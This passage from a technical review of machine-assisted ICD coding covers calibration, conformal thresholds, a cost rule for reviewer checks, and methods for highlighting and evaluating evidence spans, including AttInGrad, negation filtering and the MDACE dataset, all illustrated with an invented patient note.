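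There is little recent evidence on calibration for ICD codes. Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*, tested selective prediction on the 50 most common ICD-10 codes in MIMIC-IV. They first had the model abstain on whole notes. Their best method combined the model's scores with a measure of how far the note was from the training notes, and achieved about a third of the possible improvement over choosing those notes at random. Three methods that ran the model repeatedly with parts of the network switched off did worse than random.

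Vazhentsev and colleagues then sent individual codes for review instead of whole notes. They measured the uncertainty of a code with probability *p* as 1 − max(*p*, 1 − *p*), which is highest at 0.5. Sending 10% of the decisions for review, or about five codes per note, raised F1 well above what the whole-note methods achieved, but sending more made F1 drop sharply. They attribute the drop to poor calibration of the individual codes, which meant that using the same cut-off for every code removed too many correct suggestions for some of them.

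On the invented note, this measure gives 0.42 for the clot, 0.31 for kidney failure, 0.29 for pneumonia and 0.06 for heart failure. Kidney failure comes second because the measure also covers codes the model did not suggest, which many review screens leave out.

Very low scores are more dangerous, because the measure counts them as certain. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) studied 25 conditions in intensive-care patients, using chest X-rays and measurements over time, such as vital signs, instead of notes. The main model's results got worse as it set aside its uncertain cases, though one would expect them to improve. Its AUC-ROC was 0.739 on all patients and 0.705 when averaged over different levels of coverage. If a patient has a rare condition but a score near zero, the model keeps the case and misses the condition.

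Some of that drop comes from the measure itself, which becomes unstable when few patients with the condition remain. Lechuga López and colleagues also report an average expected calibration error of about 2 on a scale of 100, but 49 among patients who had the condition, and conclude that the model was severely miscalibrated. The second figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because even a perfectly calibrated model can have a large error when only patients with the condition are counted. For example, if three of ten patients who score 0.3 have the condition, those scores are perfectly calibrated. But among those three the true rate is 100%, so the gap is 70 points.

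### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction uses cases with known answers to build a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) explains that this guarantee holds on average over many reports, not for any particular one.

A note can have many codes, so the simplest approach is to treat each code separately. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) does this for 11 conditions, each with its own threshold. For kidney failure, a hospital could proceed like this:

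1. Collect notes that have the code and that the model did not see in training, say 99 of them.
2. For each note, calculate 1 − *p*, which is large when the model gave the code a low score.
3. Sort these values and take number (99 + 1) × 0.9, the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.78.
4. Offer the code on every new note where 1 − *p* is at most 0.78, so where the score is at least 0.22.

The code would then appear on about 90% of the notes where it belongs, and it belongs on the invented patient's note if her doctor confirms the diagnosis. The threshold has to be set using only notes that have the code. If it were set using all notes, and the code belonged on 1% of them, a model that never offered the code would be right 99% of the time and meet the 90% target. In *Knowing what you know*, Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi (2020) describe the general problem that the usual methods cover too few difficult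 cases and make up for it on easy ones.

Rare codes are a problem here too. If a code has fewer than nine example notes, the position in step 3 is beyond the end of the list, and the only way to guarantee 90% is to offer the code on every note. The average code in the standard MIMIC-III test set has fewer than nine. Applying the procedure to thousands of codes would produce lists too long for anyone to review.

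*Fast Online Value-Maximizing Prediction Sets with Conformal Cost Control* (Lin, Trivedi and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that limits wrong codes instead. It selects the most valuable set of codes that keeps the expected number or cost of wrong ones below a limit. In the paper's hospital example, metastatic cancer weighs more than 25 times as much as diabetes without complications. All of these guarantees assume that new notes resemble the ones used to set the thresholds. If the hospital changes its note template or adopts a new edition of the codes, it has to set the thresholds again.

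### When a check is worth the time

None of these methods takes into account what a reviewer's time costs. A simple rule can do so. Let *p* be the calibrated probability that a suggested code is right, *r* the chance that the reviewer catches the error if it is wrong, *L* the cost of a wrong code and *c* the cost of one check. A check prevents a loss of *L* only if the code is wrong and the reviewer notices, so on average it saves (1 − *p*) × *r* × *L*. The reviewer should check when

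(1 − *p*) × *r* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *c* / (*r* × *L*)

Take the cost of one check as the unit, so *c* = 1. Suppose that a wrong code costs as much as 20 checks and that the reviewer catches 70% of errors. The cut-off is 1 − 1/14, or about 0.93. If the invented scores are calibrated, the rule gives:

| Suggestion | *p* | Average saving, (1 − *p*) × 14 | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|
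| Heart failure | 0.94 | 0.84 | No |
| Pneumonia | 0.71 | 4.06 | Yes |
| Acute clot | 0.58 | 5.88 | Yes |

The reviewer checks the two wrong codes and skips the right one, but the decision on heart failure is close. If only 90% of suggestions with that score are right, the average saving is 1.4 and she should check it. She should also check it if a wrong code costs more than about 24 checks, which is plausible for the main diagnosis, since that largely determines the payment. *L* should therefore vary with the code.

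If the reviewer catches only 30% of errors (*r* = 0.3), the cut-off falls to 0.83 and fewer checks are worthwhile. The hospital would then do better to improve the checks than to skip them. It has to measure *r* before it can use the rule.

The rule leaves out the harm done when a reviewer rejects a correct code. If she does so 5% of the time and each mistake also costs 20, these mistakes add an average of 1 to the cost of checking a correct code. The condition becomes 14 × (1 − *p*) > 1 + *p*, and the cut-off drops from 0.93 to 0.87. The rule also treats every check as separate, although a reviewer who has just read the note to check the pneumonia code can check the clot code in a few seconds. Reviewers should still check a random sample of suggestions above the cut-off, because otherwise the hospital will not notice when their scores stop being reliable.

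The largest omission is kidney failure. Its score of 0.31 is below the threshold, so a reviewer who sees only the suggestions won't see the code, whatever the values of *r*, *L* and *c*. For a code that the model left out, the chance of an error is *p* instead of 1 − *p*, so with the same costs a check would save 0.31 × 14, or 4.34 on average, which is more than the check on pneumonia saves. Asking the doctor would be worthwhile even if it cost as much as three ordinary checks.

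## Showing the reviewer the words behind a code

To check the pneumonia code, a reviewer has to find where the doctor wrote about pneumonia. That takes seconds in the invented summary but longer in a typical MIMIC-III summary, which has about 1,400 words and 14 codes. For each code they suggest, many systems therefore highlight an evidence span, which is a stretch of the note that supports the code. Some methods look for the words that influenced the model's score, and others look for the words a human coder would cite, whether or not they influenced the score. These can be different words, and the reviewer can't tell from the highlight which kind of method chose them.

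### Attention in CAML

Mullenbach and colleagues designed CAML to pick out different words for different codes. It does this with attention, a set of weights that determines how much each part of the note counts towards a code. For one code, the calculation has five steps:

1. The network represents each word as a list of 100 numbers. A filter slides along the note and combines ten neighbouring words at a time, which gives a new list, *h*ₙ, for each position *n*.
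2. Each code has its own list of learned numbers, *u*. The network multiplies *u* and *h*ₙ entry by entry and adds up the products to get a raw score for the position, *s*ₙ.
3. The softmax function turns the raw scores into weights that are all positive and add up to 1: αₙ = e^(*s*ₙ) / Σₘ e^(*s*ₘ).
4. The network uses these weights to combine all the positions into one list: *v* = Σₙ αₙ*h*ₙ.
5. A second learned list, β, and a constant, *b*, turn *v* into a total for the code, and the sigmoid function converts the total into the score: σ(β · *v* + *b*).

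Suppose only three positions in the invented summary matter for the pneumonia code, 486. Their raw scores are 2 for "pneumonia", 1 for "antibiotics" and 0 for "ruled out". The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A highlight based on these weights marks "pneumonia", perhaps marks "antibiotics" more faintly, and leaves "ruled out" unmarked, even though those words refute the code.

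The weights are only part of the calculation. Each position contributes its weight times a value of its own, β · *h*ₙ, and that value can be negative. Here are some invented values, with *b* set to 0:

| Words | Weight | Value | Contribution | Score for 486 if the words are hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pneumonia" | 0.67 | +1.5 | +1.00 | 0.41 |
| "antibiotics" | 0.24 | +1.0 | +0.24 | 0.70 |
| "ruled out" | 0.09 | −4.0 | −0.36 | 0.80 |

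The contributions add up to 0.88, and σ(0.88) is 0.71, the score that put pneumonia on the list. Hiding "ruled out" would change the score much more than hiding "antibiotics", even though "ruled out" has the smaller weight. The model made a wrong suggestion because it gave "ruled out" too little weight. The highlight shows that low weight accurately, but it doesn't help the reviewer notice the mistake.

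Giving "ruled out" a larger attention weight would not make the highlight much clearer. If its raw score were also 2, its weight would be 0.42, and the score for pneumonia would fall to 0.29, below the threshold. But a reviewer who looked up the code anyway would see "pneumonia" and "ruled out" in the same colour, because attention weights are never negative.

The weights also always add up to 1, so some words will rank highest in any note. Even if a model suggests a code regardless of what the note says, as the Danish model sometimes did, there will still be words to highlight.

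To produce a readable snippet, Mullenbach and colleagues took the four consecutive words that mattered most and added five words on either side. If the top four words in the invented summary are "pneumonia suspected on admission", the snippet also includes "good response to intravenous furosemide" before them and "because of a hazy right" after them. It leaves out the words "ruled out", which come about 15 words later.

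Their snippets also came from the cleaned text, which has no numbers. One snippet for a heart failure code includes "systolic dysfunction with ef of seen on recent echo". The missing number is the ejection fraction (EF), the share of its blood that the heart pumps out with each beat. An interface should use the snippet's position to show the original text.

PLM-ICD and many other newer models keep this kind of attention but replace the sliding filter with a transformer, a network in which each position can take in information from distant words. So a large weight at one position may have little to do with the word there. Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) found in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* that attention often fell on punctuation marks. They suspect that the network stores information about the surrounding text there.

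### Gradients and hidden words

Another way to rate a word is to calculate how much the code's score changes when the numbers that represent the word change very slightly. Each number's gradient is the rate at which the score changes as that number increases. A method called InputXGrad multiplies each number by its gradient. In the version that Edin and colleagues used, the word's rating is the square root of the sum of the squares of these products.

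Their own method, AttInGrad, multiplies this length by the attention weight:

rating of word *n* = αₙ × ‖*x*ₙ ⊙ ∂*f*/∂*x*ₙ‖

Here *x*ₙ is the word's list of numbers, *f* is the model's output for the code, ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and ‖ ‖ is the length. If each list had only two numbers, the three positions might come out like this:

| Words | Attention weight | Numbers times gradients | Length | AttInGrad |
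|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pneumonia" | 0.67 | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| "antibiotics" | 0.24 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| "ruled out" | 0.09 | −0.3, −0.4 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Edin and colleagues combined the two methods because the methods often went wrong on different words. The combined method gives a low rating to a comma with a large attention weight and a small gradient, and also to a word with a large gradient and a small attention weight. In the example, "ruled out" now rates higher than "antibiotics", but "pneumonia" still rates well above both.

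AttInGrad can't show that "ruled out" counts against the code, because it uses a length, which is never negative. Adding up the products instead would keep the sign. The sums are +0.8, +0.2 and −0.7, and an interface could show the negative one in a different colour. They would still be only a rough guide to the effect of removing a word, because that is a large change and a gradient describes tiny ones.

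A more direct test is to hide a word and run the model again. In the attention example, hiding "ruled out" raises the score from 0.71 to 0.80, so those words count against pneumonia. This is slow because a typical summary needs about 1,400 runs, one for each word. Two well-known methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, hide many random sets of words and fit a simple formula to the results. Edin and colleagues needed around 45 minutes per note for these methods on a powerful graphics processor, which is too long for a hospital to run them while a reviewer waits.

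Training can also make the model depend on fewer irrelevant words. Edin and colleagues tried token masking, among other methods. They searched for a mask that hid as much of the input as possible while barely changing the model's predictions, then trained the model to give the same scores with and without the mask. The masks hid around 90% of the input. An earlier method trains the attention weights to match evidence that human coders have marked, but this is expensive because every version of every code system needs its own markings.

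### Simpler models that imitate the classifier

The methods so far examine the coding model itself. Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, instead trained simpler models to imitate DR-CAML, a variant of CAML that also uses the official code descriptions. They ran DR-CAML on the MIMIC-III summaries, saved its probability for every code, and trained one linear model per code to reproduce those probabilities. The training data for the linear models did not include the codes that the hospital had assigned.

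A linear model of this kind has one weight for each word in the vocabulary. It adds up the weights of the words in the note, so anyone can see how much each word contributed. Wood-Doughty and colleagues chose the four consecutive words with the highest average weight and, like Mullenbach's team, added five words on either side.

LIME also uses a linear model but fits a new one for each prediction. This method applies the same weights to every note, so a hospital could print the most important words for code 486 and have a coder look for odd ones before anyone uses the system. The method also works for a commercial product whose inner workings are secret, because it needs only the notes and the product's scores.

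The linear model ignores word order, so "ruled" has the same effect on the pneumonia score in "pneumonia ruled out" as in "stroke ruled out, pneumonia confirmed". If the original model can tell these apart, its linear imitation misrepresents how it does so. Wood-Doughty and colleagues suggest checking whether the two models agree on any important prediction. This will catch some failures but not all, because two models can reach the same score using different words.

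Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes to Support Humans*, applied the idea to a transformer model and called the result xRAC-KD. They also corrected a mismatch in the training. A linear model can produce any number, while a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. Wood-Doughty and colleagues had trained on the logarithm of the probability, which does not keep the imitation's outputs below 1. Kim and colleagues used the logit instead:

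*q* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The logit function reverses the sigmoid function. It converts a probability of 0.71 to about 0.90, the linear model is trained to predict that value, and the sigmoid converts the model's prediction back into a valid probability.

### Removing negated conditions before prediction

If a model gives too little weight to "ruled out", one remedy is to remove ruled-out conditions before it makes a prediction. Douglas, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, did this in four steps:

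1. One model finds the clinical entities in the note, which are disorders, normal and abnormal findings, procedures, medications and relevant background such as allergies. It includes details such as the side of the body in the same entity.
2. A second model looks at each entity in its sentence and labels it as present, absent, possible, hypothetical or about someone else, such as a relative.
3. The program deletes normal findings and everything labelled absent or hypothetical. It puts "Possible:" before uncertain entities and "Family history:" before those about someone else. The remaining entities stay in their original order under their section headings.
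4. A coding model predicts codes from this shortened note, and AttInGrad rates its words. If a highly rated word is part of an entity, the system highlights the whole entity.

The first three steps cut the median MIMIC-IV summary from 1,627 words to 353. Negated mentions are common. In their hand-labelled sample, Douglas and colleagues marked a fifth of the entities as absent.

Highlighting whole entities can add words that a reviewer needs. In one example, a human annotator had marked only "MI", short for myocardial infarction, or heart attack. The system highlighted "history of large anterior MI in past", which shows that the heart attack was an old one. The highlight for the clot in the invented summary likewise needs to include "in 2009", because "deep vein thrombosis" alone suggests an acute clot.

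One weakness of the second model is that it judges each mention of a disease only from the sentence it appears in. In the pneumonia example, it would probably label "Pneumonia suspected on admission" as possible and "Pneumonia ruled out" as absent. The program would then keep "Possible: pneumonia" and delete the sentence that rules it out. Douglas and colleagues keep possible diagnoses because US rules allow coders to code them for inpatients, but the rules allow this only if the doctor is still unsure at discharge.

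Similarly, the filter would keep the abnormal creatinine result of 2.4 but might delete the two results of 1.1 as normal findings. Without them, the reviewer can't see that creatinine rose and fell again. A system that filters the note for the model should therefore still show the reviewer the original note.

### Evidence from language models

A large language model can write out the evidence for a code. Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, gave Google's Gemini a note and one of the note's codes, and asked for the passages that support the code. They did this one code at a time because the model left out evidence when they gave it all the codes at once. The passages did not always match the note's wording exactly, so a second program had to locate them in the note.

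Asking a second model to find words that support a code can produce useful highlights for any coding system, but they don't show why the system suggested the code. If PLM-ICD suggests pneumonia and Gemini then finds "pneumonia suspected on admission", PLM-ICD may have based its suggestion mainly on the antibiotics. The request is also one-sided because it asks for support for pneumonia and not for contrary evidence such as "ruled out".

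Other systems find the evidence before they choose any codes. In *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025), a language model first copies passages that might justify a code. For each passage, a search retrieves ten terms from the alphabetical index of ICD-10, and the model picks the ones that fit. Later steps check the resulting codes against the guidelines and against each other. A reviewer can trace each code back through the index term to the passage and see where an error occurred. The first step is the weak point, because a condition the model misses there is unlikely to get a code later.

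In *From Documents to Spans*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in this order. Their method, span-centric learning, starts with a collection of short passages paired with codes. To build the collection, they gave a language model the MIMIC-IV summaries and the hospital's codes, and had it extract a supporting passage for each code or report that there was none. The language model found support for 78.2% of about 1.77 million code assignments and none for 20.6%. The program could not parse the remaining answers.

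The hospital's codes in the 20.6% may still be correct, because the evidence may be elsewhere in the record or the model may have missed it. The 78.2% may be too high, because the model was given the code it had to support, and in a later check a language model accepted only about 77% of the passages in the initial collection as adequate support for their codes. Still, the result suggests that a system limited to the summary will have nothing to highlight for many correct codes. It should then report that it found no evidence instead of highlighting the nearest match.

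Zhang and colleagues kept up to ten passages per code and added terms from the alphabetical index and the official descriptions. For codes with too few examples, a language model wrote new passages, and another check rejected those that sounded unnatural or left out a detail the code requires.

In the first stage of training, the model learned to produce codes from about 200,000 short passages. In the second, it trained on 248 complete documents, writing each piece of evidence first, then its code and the code's official description. Each batch in the second stage combined one document with 15 short passages so that the model would not forget what it had learned in the first.

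Short passages are an easy way to teach a model about rare codes, but they contain little context. A passage that consists of the word "pneumonia" teaches the model to connect that word with a pneumonia code. The model has to rely mainly on the 248 documents to learn that the code doesn't apply when pneumonia is "ruled out".

### Quotations and rationales

A system can automatically check whether a quotation appears in the note. Most quotations from Zhang's model appeared word for word. The exceptions were mainly small changes. For example, the model wrote "Macrosytosis" for "Macrocytosis", "fell from a ladder" for "fall from ladder", and "ventricular fibrillation" for the abbreviation "vfib".

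A more tolerant search would match most of these, but it has to be used with care in medicine because "fever" and "no fever" differ by only one short word. The interface should label approximate matches as such and display the doctor's words for them.

Even an exact match can send the reviewer to the wrong passage. The word "pneumonia" occurs twice in the invented summary, and a simple text search stops at the first, where the doctor only suspected the disease. The model should quote enough words to identify the passage, or the system should display every match.

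A rationale is an explanation in the model's own words. For the pneumonia code, a model might write that the patient had an abnormal X-ray and received antibiotics, which is consistent with pneumonia. Both facts are in the note, and the explanation sounds reasonable, but it leaves out the doctor's conclusion. A text search can't detect that omission, so the reviewer has to compare the rationale with the whole note, which takes about as long as checking the code without a rationale.

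Some models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Motzfeldt and colleagues used such models because they performed better, but they conclude, citing several studies, that this reasoning does not faithfully reflect how current models reach their decisions. A quotation from the note does not prove how the model chose a code either, even if the model wrote the quotation first, because the model had access to the entire note when it chose the code.

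However, a rationale can connect facts, which quotations can't. For example, it could link the three creatinine values to a possible kidney injury. A sensible compromise is to allow a short rationale but require a quotation for every fact in it. The reviewer can then check the facts quickly and judge the connection herself, or ask the doctor about it.

### What to put on the screen

The first choice is how much text to show around a highlighted span. Kim and colleagues print two snippets that their methods selected for the code for dental caries (tooth decay). The four top-rated words are "and right heart catheterization" in one and "s p exploratory laparotomy" in the other, where "s p" means "status post", or after. Neither phrase concerns teeth, and the only relevant words, about dental extractions, are among the five extra words on one side. Without the extra words, a reviewer would dismiss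 both highlights. Even with them, she would have to look elsewhere for the diagnosis, because dentists also remove teeth for other reasons. Showing the full sentence, with a link to its place in the note, is safer than showing a fixed number of words.

Many codes also need more than one span. In MDACE, a set of MIMIC-III records in which coders marked the evidence, most codes have only one marked span, but Edin and colleagues point out that the coders may have marked only the first mention of a condition. For the invented patient, the first mention of pneumonia is the suspicion at admission, so a system trained on such markings could easily show the reviewer only that span. Li and colleagues had medical professionals mark 150 MIMIC-IV summaries more fully, including indirect evidence such as medications. They marked about 36 spans per summary for 15 codes, or two to three per code.

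If the spans come from different days, the reviewer needs to see them in order, with the day next to each one. The creatinine values of 1.1, 2.4 and 1.1, for example, are useful only as a series. The reviewer also needs the section heading. In the invented summary, the clot appears under "Past history", and a reviewer who sees that heading and the year 2009 can reject the code for an acute clot without opening the note.

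Evidence against a code needs its own label, since a reviewer will probably take any highlight as support. Douglas and colleagues use labels to delete negated mentions, but a system could instead keep a mention of pneumonia marked absent and show it as evidence against the code. A language model could also search for passages for and against the code. The studies described here focused on finding support, so they provide little evidence on whether reviewers make better decisions when they see both kinds of passage.

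For the pneumonia code, such a display might look like this, with the latest statement first:

| When | Words in the note | Relation to code 486 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | "Pneumonia ruled out, antibiotics stopped on day 3" | Against |
| After admission, no date given | "No fever, cultures negative, repeat X-ray clear" | Against |
| Admission | "antibiotics started" | Indirect support |
| Admission | "Pneumonia suspected on admission because of a hazy right lung base on X-ray" | Support, but uncertain |

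Four rows for each of 15 codes would make 60 rows, too many to read for every patient. The interface could show only the top row for each code at first and let the reviewer open the others. In this example, the top row is enough to reject the code.

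## Testing whether the highlighted words can be relied on

An explanation is faithful if it shows what led the model to its prediction, and plausible if it matches the evidence a human expert would cite. A highlight can be one without the other. Suppose the model suggests an acute clot, 453.40, for the invented patient mainly because of the words "ankle swelling", although heart failure is causing her swelling. Highlighting "ankle swelling" would be faithful but not plausible, because no coder would cite swelling as proof of a clot. Highlighting "deep vein thrombosis of the left leg" would be plausible, because a coder looking for a clot would point to the same words, but unfaithful, because they had little effect on the score.

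A plausible but unfaithful highlight is the more dangerous kind. "Deep vein thrombosis" gives a reviewer a ready reason to accept the code, whereas "ankle swelling" shows her that the model has guessed badly, and at worst she loses some time looking through the note. Edin and colleagues warn that plausible but unfaithful explanations may convince coders to accept wrong codes. They argue that when a model relies on irrelevant words, its explanation can look plausible only if it doesn't reflect the model's actual reasoning. The harm is smaller when the code is right, because the highlighted words then support it whatever the model's reasons were.

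### Keeping or removing the highlighted words

Tests of faithfulness change the note and run the model again. If *f*(*x*) is a code's score on the full note *x*, and *r* is the highlighted words, researchers calculate two differences:

sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*r* alone)

comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *r*)

If the highlighted words drove the prediction, the model should give nearly the same score when it receives only those words, so sufficiency should be low. (The name is confusing, because a low number means the words are sufficient.) The score should also fall sharply when they are removed, so comprehensiveness should be high.

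In the simplified attention example for pneumonia, only three parts of the note mattered and the score was 0.71. Three possible highlights give these results:

| Highlighted words | Score with only these words | Sufficiency | Score without them | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pneumonia" | 0.82 | −0.11 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| "antibiotics" | 0.73 | −0.02 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| "pneumonia" and "ruled out" | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.73 | −0.02 |

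Removing "pneumonia" lowers the score by 0.30, which shows that the model depends on that word. "Antibiotics" does well on sufficiency, but removing it barely changes the score, so researchers report both sufficiency and the effect of removal.

The last highlight is the one a reviewer needs, but it has the worst result on both measures. "Pneumonia" raises the score and "ruled out" lowers it, so removing both barely changes it. Tuning a system to do well on these tests therefore tends to produce highlights that leave out the evidence against a code.

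Deleting words also creates text that no doctor would write. A model trained on complete summaries may react unpredictably to a note that consists only of the word "pneumonia", so part of the change in score may come from the strange input. Deletion can also change the meaning of the remaining text. Without "ruled out", the invented summary says "Pneumonia, antibiotics stopped on day 3", which reads like a diagnosis. One partial remedy is to delete the same number of random words and compare how much the score changes. Another is to have a clinician rewrite the sentence, for example with "confirmed" in place of "ruled out", and check that the score rises. This is slower, but it gives the model a note that a doctor could have written.

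Li and colleagues ran both tests on whole lists of codes and measured the loss of precision instead of the change in one score. When they kept only the 200 tokens with the highest attention weights, or 11–16% of the text, PLM-ICD's precision fell by about 10% on the 50 most common codes and 25% on the full set. When they removed the highlighted tokens instead, PLM-ICD lost less precision than the older model LAAT, apparently because the remaining text still contained enough evidence for it to predict the codes. Summaries often repeat a diagnosis, as the invented one does with heart failure, so comprehensiveness can be low even when the highlight is correct.

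### Comparing highlights with an expert's

Researchers measure plausibility by comparing the highlighted words with those an expert marked. Token-level precision is the share of highlighted words that the expert also marked, and recall is the share of expert-marked words that the system highlighted.

For the heart failure code, suppose a coder marks the six words of the discharge diagnosis, "acute decompensation of systolic heart failure". The system highlights "systolic heart failure" there and again in the first sentence of the summary. Three of the six words it highlights match the coder's, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.50.

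A position-independent match ignores where the words are. All six highlighted words then count as right, which raises precision to 1.00 and F1 to 0.67. An exact span match gives 0 because it requires the whole phrase. The same useful highlight can score 0, 0.50 or 0.67, so results from different papers are comparable only if they use the same measure. Ignoring position can also make the score too high, because "pneumonia" in "pneumonia suspected" would match "pneumonia" in "pneumonia ruled out".

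### Asking people to rate the snippets

Researchers can also ask people whether a snippet explains a code. Mullenbach and colleagues gave one physician the snippets for 100 randomly chosen predicted codes. For each code, he saw a snippet from each of four methods, without knowing which method had produced it. He selected all the snippets that adequately explained the code and could mark some as highly informative.

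| Source of the snippet | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| CAML's attention weights | 46 | 22 |
| Similarity to the code's official description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Neural network without attention | 36 | 13 |

The similarity method doesn't use a coding model, but searches the note for the four consecutive words most similar to the code's description. It did about as well as CAML, and with one physician and 100 codes, a difference of two could easily be chance. The comparison favoured the similarity method somewhat, because Mullenbach and colleagues left out cases where nothing in the note resembled the description, which happens for about 12% of the note-code pairs in the test set. Still, a text search can't show why CAML predicted a code, and its snippets were rated about as highly as CAML's, so the physician's ratings are no evidence that the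 attention snippets explain CAML's predictions.

Kim and colleagues ran a much larger test with two groups of their own annotators, two people without coding experience and six certified professional coders. They used 3,813 predictions on which their attention-based model and its linear imitation agreed. For each, the annotators rated one snippet from each model as highly informative, informative or irrelevant. The order of the two snippets varied, and the annotators did not know which model had produced which. These are the shares rated informative or highly informative:

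| Source of the snippet | Lay annotators | Professional coders |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 79.75% | 62.34% |
| Linear imitation | 57.25% | 9.36% |

The coders were much stricter, especially about the linear imitation. The groups also disagreed about which snippets were good. Both chose only 39% of the attention snippets that either group called highly informative. If a developer asks colleagues without coding experience to rate the highlights, the ratings will probably be far too favourable.

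Even the coders' ratings don't show that the snippets help to catch errors. Their instructions were to rate a snippet as informative if it adequately explained the code or was close in meaning to the code's description. "Pneumonia suspected on admission" could easily be rated informative for code 486 (pneumonia), even if the patient did not have pneumonia.

### MDACE

Asking people to rate every new method is slow, but a set of notes with the evidence already marked can be reused. Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) published the first such set for ICD coding, *MDACE*. They took the hospital stays from the standard MIMIC-III test set and hired two teams of two professional coders. One team coded 302 charts for hospital billing and marked 3,934 evidence spans. The other coded 52 of the same charts for professional fees, which pay for the work of individual doctors, and marked 5,563 spans.

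The professional-fee charts have about eight times as many spans per chart as the inpatient charts because the two teams of coders had different instructions. The inpatient coders marked only enough evidence to justify each code, while the professional-fee coders had to mark all the evidence they could find. Most later studies use the inpatient set, where a system can lose precision for highlighting a second, equally good mention of a condition such as hypertension.

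After discussing their differences on three charts, the teams reached agreement of 0.97 and 0.96 (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect). Before the discussion, agreement was 0.53 for the inpatient coders and 0.24 for the professional-fee coders. Some of the disagreement was harmless, such as marking the same condition in different notes, but it shows that one coder's marks are not the only correct answer. Some marks are also incomplete. For example, Cheng and colleagues found that a coder had marked only "effusions" instead of "bilateral pleural effusions", and they tried to correct such cases.

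MDACE contains both ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes. Edin and colleagues describe them as ICD-9 codes, while Motzfeldt and colleagues chose the dataset partly because it directly supports ICD-10. MDACE's coders worked through each chart from scratch in ICD-10, but could see the hospital's original ICD-9 codes and their possible ICD-10 equivalents. Software then converted the new codes back to ICD-9 using an official conversion table. For 92% of the inpatient spans, either a coder had confirmed the pair of codes or the table had only one match.

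The ICD-9 codes in MDACE are therefore not the original MIMIC-III labels. The inpatient coders could see the hospital's 5,250 codes but confirmed only 2,370 of them (45.1%). Missing surgical notes explain part of the gap, because coders can't assign a procedure code without a surgical note, and procedure codes made up a third of the unconfirmed codes. Cheng and colleagues suspect that changes in the coding rules explain more of it, but could not check this.

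A model's results depend heavily on which labels it is tested against. When Li and colleagues tested PLM-ICD on the same stays, its precision at eight codes was 78% against the hospital's codes and 55% against those in MDACE. They conclude that testing on MDACE underestimates how well trained models perform. They may be right, but the higher figure partly reflects how well the model copies the hospital's coding habits, including its use of codes for which two professionals found no evidence.

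### Results on MDACE

Edin and colleagues tested their highlighting methods on 61 discharge summaries from the inpatient set. They trained each model ten times from different random starting points and averaged the results. Some models had ordinary training, while others also learned to match their attention weights to the coders' marks. All figures are percentages:

| Highlighting method | Training | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cases with no highlight |
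|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Ordinary | 35.9 | 37.7 | 36.6 | 21.1 |
| Attention | With coders' marks | 41.7 | 42.9 | 42.2 | 13.5 |
| InputXGrad | Ordinary | 31.0 | 32.7 | 31.6 | 9.5 |
| InputXGrad | With coders' marks | 30.7 | 33.7 | 32.0 | 7.3 |
| AttInGrad | Ordinary | 40.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 3.0 |
| AttInGrad | With token masking | 40.2 | 43.9 | 41.9 | 2.8 |

An F1 of 42 may understate how useful the highlights are, because the coders' spans are only about two tokens long and often leave out repeated mentions. The best methods highlighted at least one token in about 60% of the marked spans, which may be enough for a reviewer to find the right place in the note.

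AttInGrad with token masking agreed with expert coders as well as the supervised attention method did, without using the coders' marks in training. It was also more faithful, with a sufficiency score half that of supervised attention (lower is better). Two methods can therefore agree with experts equally well even when one reflects the model's reasons much better.

Training on the coders' marks raised the F1 of attention by more than five points but hardly changed that of InputXGrad. If the model had learned to rely on the words that coders cite, both methods should have improved. Edin and colleagues therefore suspect that the training mainly corrected faults in the attention weights and left the model's underlying logic largely unchanged. A hospital that pays for such marks may get better-looking highlights without changing how the model assigns codes.

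The quality of attention highlights also varied by chance between training runs. Under ordinary training, their F1 had a standard deviation of about five points over the ten runs, compared with about one for InputXGrad. Much of this variation came from highlights on punctuation and similar tokens, which made up 32% of the text but only 6% of the coders' evidence. Ignoring those tokens raised attention's F1 from 36.5 to 40.2. A good result for one trained model may not hold for the next version, so developers should repeat the test whenever they retrain.

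Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Evidence*, looked at the same models from a coder's point of view. They took the supervised and the unsupervised model with the best highlights and compared those highlights with the 586 pieces of evidence marked in the 61 summaries. The supervised model found at least one correct token in roughly 80% of cases, but exact matches were much rarer. When a highlight missed the marked words completely, two of the researchers checked whether it meant the same thing. They judged that it did in about half of these cases, but they had only basic medical knowledge and ignored the context.

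The models also sometimes highlighted words that a coder should not rely on, such as "ACE", a class of blood pressure drugs, for hypertension and "anxiety" for depression. These highlights may well be faithful, because patients with high blood pressure often take such drugs and a model can learn the connection. But under US rules, a drug alone does not justify a diagnosis code.

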